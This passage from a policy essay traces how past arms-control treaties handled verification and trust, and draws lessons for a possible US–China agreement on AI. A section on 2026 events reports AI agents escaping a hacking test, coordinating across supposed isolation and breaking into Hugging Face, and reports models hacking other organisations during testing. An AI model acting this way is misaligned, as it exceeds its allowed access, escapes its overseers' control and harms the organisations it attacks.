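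The Partial Test Ban Treaty came two months later, but it had taken longer to reach. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Negotiators then spent years on how to verify a ban on underground tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union regarded compulsory visits as espionage. It accepted a few in principle, but the two sides never agreed on a number. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and finished the text in under two weeks. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from a distance, but underground testing continued for decades.

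### Checks that exposed few secrets

The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the superpowers' quarrel over inspection by sending inspectors mainly to other countries. Ireland raised the idea in 1958, when only three states had nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep that number small, so they needed little trust in each other to cooperate. The treaty required states without nuclear weapons, but not the five recognised nuclear powers, to accept checks by the existing International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them, and in 1997 the agency adopted a protocol giving it wider access in countries that accept it.

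SALT I limited the superpowers' own forces without admitting inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares it with President Johnson's failed 1964 freeze proposal, which would have required inspections that neither side really wanted. By the early 1970s, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines but could not count the missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

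The United States and the Soviet Union were not on good terms when they signed SALT I. President Nixon had ordered North Vietnam's harbours mined, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies, about two weeks before he flew to Moscow. The two sides also didn't need to share a motive. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. He finds that the Nixon administration combined all three in the treaty on missile defences, which was part of SALT I.

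The Biological Weapons Convention was negotiated quickly because it did not require states to open their laboratories to inspectors. Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and the United States renounced its own biological weapons the following year. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then built a vast secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the real cause only in 1992. American officials had suspected a violation by 1980, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect. The United States still resisted routine inspections, largely to protect its own biodefence programme, and in 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have introduced them.

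### The transparency–security tradeoff

Coe and Vaynman ask why arms agreements are rare when arming costs so much and two rivals could usually both gain by arming less. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the reason. A state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help an attacker. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles, for example, may also reveal the base's layout and defences.

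In their model, one state could arm and another monitors it. The first requirement of a deal is transparency, which means that the chance of detection must be high enough to make cheating unprofitable. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the condition is

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is also the most that a cheating state can lose. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the secret effort.

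If λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, for example, the monitoring state must have at least a one-in-three chance of detecting an effort in each period. If its rival could arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the required chance would rise to 88%.

The second requirement, security, is that what the monitoring state learns must not make attacking or building up its own arms more attractive than keeping the deal. Security therefore sets a maximum level of openness, while transparency sets a minimum. Suppose that inspections with more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal too much. A deal is then possible in the first example but not in the second, where no level of inspection meets both requirements.

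Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, and monitoring would not have to be perfect. They conclude that sufficient monitoring removes the need for trust. This holds for trust that the other side won't cheat, but whenever inspections reveal something useful to an attacker, the inspected state must still trust the inspectors' governments not to exploit it.

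Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected him. Meanwhile the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security, Iraq could have accepted them in full and avoided the 2003 invasion. That is a strong claim, since the war had several causes, but the case does show that a state with nothing illegal to hide may still refuse inspectors.

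A country may want to hide its military weakness as much as its strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military supplies had fallen, and France might then have doubted British promises to defend it. The great powers did limit large warships in that period. Those ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance without inspections.

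Coe and Vaynman identify three things that should ease the tradeoff. Better sensors can make inspectors unnecessary, as satellites did for SALT I. A neutral monitor can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else confidential, but only if both sides believe it is impartial and free of spies. Agreements between two open societies are easier because each has fewer secrets to lose. Beyond these three, inspections can be designed to reveal less, as the INF Treaty illustrates.

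### Missile inspection under the INF Treaty

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach most of Western Europe. NATO commissioned a study in late 1977 and decided in December 1979 to deploy American missiles in response while offering talks. The State Department's history, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, records that in November 1981 President Reagan proposed eliminating both sides' missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, and formal talks resumed only in March 1985.

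Satellites were not enough this time because crews could move the launchers at night. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place connected with missiles. American officials then worried that giving Soviet inspectors the same rights might expose stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether, and Washington eventually decided that it could not accept the inspections it had proposed.

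The hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and would go on assembling the SS-25, which would still be allowed. The two missiles looked alike from outside. Opening every missile would have shown which type it was, but it would also have shown the Americans how the SS-25 worked.

The solution was to keep inspectors outside the factory, as Joseph Harahan describes in his official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993). Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant, patrolled its perimeter and checked vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. An X-ray scanner called CargoScan measured part of each missile through its closed canister. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes, so the measurement could rule out an SS-20 while revealing little else. Soviet inspectors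 kept a similar watch on a plant in Magna, Utah. The US government knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but considered the risk of detection high enough.

In late 1983, soon after the first talks collapsed, the Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates. The CargoScan scanner began operating in March 1990, more than six years later and almost two years after the treaty took effect. Until then, inspectors relied on simpler measurements. The treaty did not have to wait for the scanner, but it benefited from research that began when no deal was in sight.

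Although CargoScan was designed to protect secrets, it caused the most serious dispute at the site. On 1 March 1990 the Americans asked to scan a railcar, and Soviet officials refused because they had not yet approved the equipment. The Americans watched the car for eight days. Soviet officials then removed it and sent two more out without a scan. According to Harahan, Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant revising the procedures. The scanner was in use by the end of the month.

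Political change, as well as better inspection design, may help explain the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and his government decided that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's latest book gives such political changes a larger role, arguing that leadership transitions and unrest can make arms control possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that two sides must be open to a deal in principle before the design of inspections matters. The new leadership and the new procedures arrived together, so it is unclear from this case whether either alone would have been enough.

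The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, and the right to inspect ended in 2001. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, which Russia denied. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes meetings in 2016 and 2017 of the commission responsible for such disputes. The 2016 meeting made no progress. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

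### Inspecting a civilian industry

Chemical weapons are a closer precedent for AI than missiles, because the same factories can make pesticides and ingredients for nerve gas. States had recognised the danger since the First World War and banned the use of poison gas in 1925, but they did not agree to abolish stockpiles until 1993.

Disagreement over inspection caused much of the delay. The Soviet Union long insisted that inspections be voluntary. In 1984 the US Defense Department favoured unimpeded access to all military and government facilities, while the State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected to proposing terms the United States could not itself accept. The eventual treaty allows inspections on short notice almost anywhere but lets the host cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go. Inspectors also routinely visit commercial chemical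 plants.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have worked best on weapons that governments declare, and inspectors confirmed that members destroyed the stockpiles they had reported. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons but, according to the treaty's investigators, later carried out further chemical attacks. No member requested a short-notice challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments may be reluctant to use even the inspection rights they have.

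### How much trust and time the agreements needed

The agreements of 1963 and SALT I did not require long-standing trust. War on the Rocks, drawing on cases beyond the American–Russian relationship, also concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as better ones. This counts against the view that the United States and China must build a long record of good relations before they can reach an agreement.

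Each side could check the early agreements without admitting foreigners to its military sites. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets, but it accepted none at its missile factories until the late 1980s. Agreements that allowed intrusive inspections came more than 40 years after the Baruch Plan. By then the two superpowers had used the hotline and negotiated for decades. It is hard to say whether they needed that experience, because Gorbachev's reforms and better technology arrived at about the same time.

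Inspections also built trust. Harahan records that the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, said at Votkinsk in 1989 that "conscientious fulfillment of one treaty breeds trust". He was speaking at a celebration, but participants said similar things many years later. One told The Moscow Times (2012) that a generation of officers and defence workers had learned to understand each other by working towards a common goal. This supports Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that checks can create trust, at least among those who carry them out.

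Baker and colleagues point out that crises can produce fast cooperation, but the fast agreements in these cases built on earlier work. When the Cuban crisis made governments willing to act, the hotline had already been proposed, and experts had spent years working out which nuclear tests they could detect. New START, which included on-site inspections, took less than two years because its negotiators could adapt the procedures of an earlier treaty. A crisis can push governments to sign what others have prepared, but nothing in these cases suggests that it can speed up the development of a new kind of inspection. This is the best historical support for starting technical work early, though nine famous cases are too few to establish a rule.

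Sceptics such as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argue that hostile states will not give up capabilities they consider critical, and that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits that description well. The INF Treaty only partly fits it. The United States eventually left over Russian violations, but by then the Soviet Union had destroyed a whole class of missiles under inspection.

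### The expiry of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three other agreements that the parties had already abandoned: the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

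President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits. President Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said Russia was violating it, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said real arms control was impossible without China, according to Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026). China has about 600 warheads and refuses to join until the United States and Russia make deep cuts.

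Lewis and Stein, two arms-control specialists, mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). When those six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer and that no dialogue was under way. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), written for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, though such a statement does not limit any weapons.

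New START failed even though both countries knew how to count warheads and had trained inspectors. Verification tools can still work after the political relationship needed to use them has broken down, which is a problem for the view that verification can replace trust. The treaty's end also shows how a limit agreed between two powers weakens when a third is growing, and an AI agreement between the United States and China might later face the same difficulty.

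### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds several likely similarities between verifying nuclear agreements and verifying AI agreements. In both, inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information and track equipment with civilian uses across a whole country, despite well-funded efforts to deceive them.

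But nuclear inspectors measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that experts can check such measurements against objective standards, whereas no comparable method can detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Research into the inner workings of models has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious problem for rules about how models behave, but less so for a limit on chips, which inspectors can count.

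A larger difference is AI's commercial value, which is part of why Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone". AI companies make their money from the technology that a treaty would restrict, whereas SS-20 missiles had no commercial market.

Military aircraft between the world wars raised a similar problem. The great powers could not agree to limit them, partly because factories making civilian planes could soon switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, would have made cheating on land forces easy to spot, but it would also have deprived every economy of cars and tractors. A ban on all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, would similarly make cheating easier to spot at the expense of civilian uses. It would do much less economic harm today than a ban on cars would have done, but the harm would grow as more of the economy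 came to depend on new models.

Arms inspectors also had more time to detect violations. A battleship took years to build, while the 10,000-chip training run described earlier would take three months. In the model above, the faster a party can arm, the higher the chance of detection must be. A destroyed missile is also gone unless a factory replaces it, but a developer that deletes a model's weights cannot easily prove that no copy survives.

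Most superpower treaties could work despite some cheating because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, since the first secret weapons matter most. A ban on superintelligence would be a limit of zero. If a single system could be decisive, inspectors would have to meet a stricter standard than they did for New START, for a technology that is harder to inspect.

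States may also be unwilling to spend as much on checks on AI as they did on checks on nuclear weapons, which had already been shown to work when negotiations began. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* attributes this possible reluctance to the fairly low priority governments gave AI security in 2023, but adds that this might change as the risks become more pressing.

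## Recognising the danger early enough

Governments rarely spend money to guard against a danger they do not believe in, so any plan for verified agreements depends on when leaders start to take the danger seriously. An agreement requires that the people who make a government's decisions believe the danger is real, believe it threatens their rivals too, and are willing to make some sacrifices to reduce it. Speeches about AI risk are weak evidence of this. Funding verification research or forcing companies to report serious accidents would be stronger evidence.

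The two governments will avoid a race only if both are worried enough about the harm. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model, a government will hold back only if it thinks the shared harm exceeds 16 points, the reward for racing alone. If one government puts the harm at 24 and its rival puts it at 10, the rival will race whatever the first does, and the first then does better by racing too.

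### Why timing matters

Some checks need equipment that nobody has built yet. Besides the monitoring processors and secure chips described earlier, Scher and Thiergart list several projects that must start well before anyone needs them. Chips that can run models but cannot practically train them would take at least two years to develop and test, and more time after that to mass-produce. Model weights also need protection from state hackers, or copies could end up on computers that no inspector knows about.

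Delay also increases the number of people who could break an agreement. If the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency lasted five years, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40. If the amount of computation a dollar buys also kept growing about 1.3-fold each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, the run would cost about 1/900 as much. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that more actors could then violate an agreement and enforcement would become harder. Trends this steep may not last, and they matter less if an agreement covers only the most capable models of the day.

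Bargaining gets harder once one side expects to win. In the same example from Abraham and colleagues, reaching AGI first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 20. Two evenly matched countries can each expect 60 points if both hold back, but 60 minus the shared harm if they race, so both gain from a deal. If one country comes to believe it has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 92 points to it, minus the harm. It will then accept a deal that restores even odds only if it estimates the harm at more than 32 points. It would prefer a deal that preserved its lead, but the country behind might refuse, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan.

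### Lead time and time available

The longest published lead time is for new monitoring features inside AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and then another four years before enough chips have the features. The paper puts the total at six to eight years or more and concludes that this leaves almost no margin for delay. The table shows when each method might be ready if serious work began in January 2027.

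| Method | Preparation time | Ready | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Relatively little | 2027 | Baker and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Several months at best | 2027 at the earliest | Harack and colleagues |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1–3 years | 2028–2030 | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security, in wide use | 2–5 years | 2029–2032 | Scher and Thiergart |
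| Full system for verifying rules on data-centre computation | About 5 years | 2032 | Harack and colleagues |
| New monitoring features inside chips, in wide use | 6–8 years or more | 2033–2035 or later | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

These are rough judgements, and the two estimates for new chips differ by years even though they cover much the same work. Harack and colleagues (2025) expect the system to work within five years, not after a minimum of five, and elsewhere in the same report they write of "a few years". Their estimate therefore implies a working system by 2032 if the serious effort begins in January 2027.

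Forecasts of the time available differ by about two decades, partly because they are for different events. The earliest date is March 2028, which OpenAI (2026) set in *Research acceleration* as its target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system might not be AGI, but Scher and Thiergart warn that automating AI research could make training methods improve even faster than threefold a year. Work that starts in January 2027 would have 14 months before March 2028, which is enough for whistleblower programmes and perhaps for devices outside the chips, but only for the quickest retrofits.

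The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at four to four and a half months. This rate does not give a date for AGI. If it held for five years, task length would double at least 13 times, making the tasks more than 8,000 times longer. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but even a much shorter continuation of the trend would change what a verifier has to worry about.

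In July 2026 Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system", a harder milestone, for October 2032. If Harack and colleagues' system were ready in January 2032, it would be nine months ahead of the second date. Chips that take six to eight years would be ready only after that date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The panel's definition of AGI is stricter than most because it requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every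 mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A government can decide to fund research without choosing among these forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2050, a government that funds it now will have spent some money too soon and may have to replace outdated equipment. If AGI arrives in 2032 and the research starts in 2030, the government may have to choose between an agreement it cannot check well and no agreement.

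The verification tools do not all have to be ready before AGI. States could start with inspectors and a crude limit on large training runs, which would slow development and leave more time to build better equipment. But leaders would have to be more frightened to agree to this, because the inspections would be more intrusive than with better equipment.

### From Bletchley to the warning shots of 2026

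Governments first jointly acknowledged the danger in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it contained no limits or checks. Before the next summit, in 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other leading AI researchers said that governments were not doing enough given the possibility of rapid progress, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

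Some people expect governments to act only after a warning shot, meaning an accident serious enough to convince leaders but small enough to recover from. Baker and colleagues suggest that a near miss, or an experiment giving clear evidence of a severe threat, could create a consensus that does not exist today. The events of 2026 partly test that idea.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test of hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other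 organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

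A resignation seems to have moved some senators more than the break-in did. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to unnamed sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune then worked on a safety bill, largely because of his departure.

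By December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. A government needs the legal power to restrain its companies before it can credibly promise another country that it will. But most of the bill's measures would only take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

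Voters are worried too. In a September poll reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November midterms. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and want tighter rules, but AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. A treaty would be even harder to achieve, because it needs a president willing to negotiate it and 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats.

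The warning shots of 2026 changed the American debate within months, but by early December they had not produced a federal law on frontier AI or any international limit. Nobody died in these incidents, and a worse one might prompt more action. But waiting for one is a poor plan, because if a disaster convinced governments only in 2030, the tools that take five years to build would not be ready until 2035. The crises that led to past treaties helped most when earlier work had left negotiators with something ready to sign.

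### The September declaration

Outside the United States, the clearest response was a joint statement that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that evaded safeguards during testing and gained access to real-world systems. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

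The original 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Besides Finland and Norway, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. The statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds. The Straits Times added that the statement does not explicitly call for a slowdown.

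Even so, the statement goes beyond Bletchley, because heads of government have now endorsed verification as a possible job for an international body. But the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, did not sign it. The signatories can build institutions and fund research without them, but can't give either country any assurance about the other.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the approach is a distraction. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws against hacking now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This could deter recklessness much sooner than a treaty, and governments could do both. But prosecuting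 American executives would not restrain a Chinese developer, so it would not solve the rivalry problem.

Britain and France signed a later text. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists them among nine governments that signed on 9 November, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This commitment addresses what went wrong in July more closely than the American kill-switch bill does. The list does not include Google, Meta, xAI or the American and Chinese governments.

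### Where Trump and Xi stand

President Trump says AI poses a danger but rejects international rules to deal with it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. He then said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that might control or stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At home he prefers self-policing. In September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading AI companies, and his administration has since given the companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

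President Xi sounded more cooperative. He told Trump on the same day that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on China's official news agency. Xi gave up little by saying this, because China had not joined the September declaration at its launch, and a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down.

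The two governments' agreement to set up an incident channel suggests that they see some of the danger as shared, but neither has yet accepted a limit on its own AI because of it. Washington has accepted disruption from export controls, but these are mainly meant to keep AI from rivals. According to Fortune (2026), by late July it had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, and Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. These measures show that a government can act fast on AI when it believes in a threat, but not that it believes the threat is shared.

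### Why recognition may come late

Experts have not agreed on an estimate of the risk that leaders could act on. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", but that covers a wider range of outcomes and has no deadline. Neither figure is based on measurement, and a sceptical minister can find a forecaster who thinks AGI is decades away.

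AP reports that Trump sees AI as an engine of the American stock market, so he also has a financial reason not to listen to warnings that might lower share prices.

The people giving the warnings also have credibility problems. In March 2023 a widely publicised letter asked companies to pause the development of more powerful AI for six months, and no major company did. CBS News reports that Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Companies have also exaggerated what their models can do. This makes it easy to conclude that talk of catastrophe is another form of advertising, or an attempt to burden smaller competitors with rules.

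Max Tegmark, whose group organised the 2023 letter, accepts that there is a lot of hype but says AI has still advanced faster over four years than most people predicted. Evidence from outside the companies is a better answer to distrust. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is one example, and both declarations call for more independent evaluation. Governments also prepare for wars and epidemics whose likelihood experts dispute. A disputed risk may not justify stopping the training of large models, but it can easily justify paying engineers to work out how to verify that training has stopped.

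### Recognition that speeds up the race

Leaders who become convinced that AI is powerful may decide to get it first. In 1939 physicists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and their warning helped start the American bomb project.

Abraham and colleagues' model shows when this is likely. Suppose both governments put the shared harm at 24, so each will hold back if it trusts the other. If they then decide that being first is worth 200 points instead of 100, the reward for racing alone rises from 16 to 36, and both will race unless their estimate of the harm also rises above 36. Recognising the danger therefore helps only if leaders' estimate of the harm rises enough to stay above the reward for racing alone.

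The 2026 incidents could have made leaders either more cautious about AI agents or keener to have them. A general who read about the Hugging Face attack might have noticed that the operators had lost control of their agents, or that 700 agents could organise a cyberattack by themselves. Katzke and Futerman would say that both observations are correct and that the second makes the first more frightening. That is a reason to publish evidence about failures of control as well as test scores, and for governments to discuss those failures with their rivals, though neither step guarantees that leaders will respond cautiously.

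### Rules made too early

Acting early can also mean writing the wrong rules. A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would become much weaker if training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year. After five years, a run just under the limit could produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. The best thing to regulate may also change. Scher and Thiergart use limits on training compute as a stand-in because AI safety science is too immature to support better rules, and they expect that agreements may later have to cover how developers adjust or run finished models.

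Early steps to make verification easier could backfire too. Scher and Thiergart suggest tightening controls on chip exports so that fewer countries hold large stocks, but they admit this might speed up China's own chip production and reduce American influence. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power.

However, much of the preparation does not depend on the final rules. Baker and colleagues point out that checking almost any rule about AI development involves the same problem of establishing what models, data and code a data centre has used. Governments could work on that now and leave the thresholds to negotiators, who could also agree to revise them regularly.

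Governments could also try out rules at home first. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, regulators can already run domestic reporting and licensing using cloud companies' records and customer identity checks. A government that learned from those rules which activities are dangerous and which reports are useless would be less likely to put a bad rule into a treaty.

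## Building trust between the United States and China

A government that takes the danger of AI seriously will still race if it expects its rival to race. In the trust dilemma described earlier, it will hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. American and Chinese officials have to infer each other's intentions from behaviour, and some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence than others.

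### Small steps and costly signals

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for Cold War rivals to build trust. One side would announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out on schedule without waiting for a deal, and invite the other side to respond. If the rival responded, the next step could be larger; if not, the first side would keep making small offers for a while. No step should weaken the first side's ability to defend itself, and the rival should be able to see that each step had happened.

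President Kennedy tried something like this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and the two countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August. Negotiators had already been working on a ban for years, so his announcement was only part of the reason for the treaty.

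Osgood's method doesn't explain why a suspicious government would believe a friendly gesture, which might be a trick. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture is convincing if a state that means to exploit its rival would lose much more by making it than a state that wants mutual restraint, because the exploiter will then rarely make it. He calls such gestures costly signals. If a gesture is too small, both kinds of state will make it, so the rival can't tell them apart. If it is too large, even a state that wants restraint will be afraid to make it. One of his main cases is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops. A Soviet leader who planned to intimidate Western Europe would probably not have done that.

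Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China wants mutual restraint. They believe that a China that wants restraint would make a certain concession 90% of the time, and that a China that means to race would make it 30% of the time. In 100 such situations, China would want restraint in 50 and make the concession in 45 of those. It would mean to race in the other 50 and make the concession in 15. So 45 of the 60 concessions would come from a China that wants restraint:

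(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

One concession therefore raises the American estimate from 50% to 75%, which is enough for restraint in the trust dilemma.

The ratio between the two percentages determines how far the estimate moves. Here, a state that wants restraint is three times as likely to make the concession as one that does not. For a vague public statement, the figures might be 95% and 90%, and the estimate would rise only from 50% to 51%. More suspicious officials who start at 25% would reach 50% after the concession and would need another equally informative one to reach 75%. A follow-up concession may well be less informative, because a state that has begun a deception has good reason to continue it.

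The lack of a concession is also evidence. Only five of the 40 situations without one involve a China that wants restraint, so the estimated chance that China wants restraint drops to 12.5%. Demanding a concession as a test of good faith is therefore risky. If Chinese leaders who wanted restraint might still refuse for domestic reasons, the assumed 90% chance that they would concede was too high, and the estimate should fall less.

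Nobody can measure these percentages, but the calculation suggests judging any diplomatic gesture by whether a government that meant to race would have made it too. The calculation assumes a trust dilemma, because good intentions alone are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

### US–China talks from 2024 to November 2026

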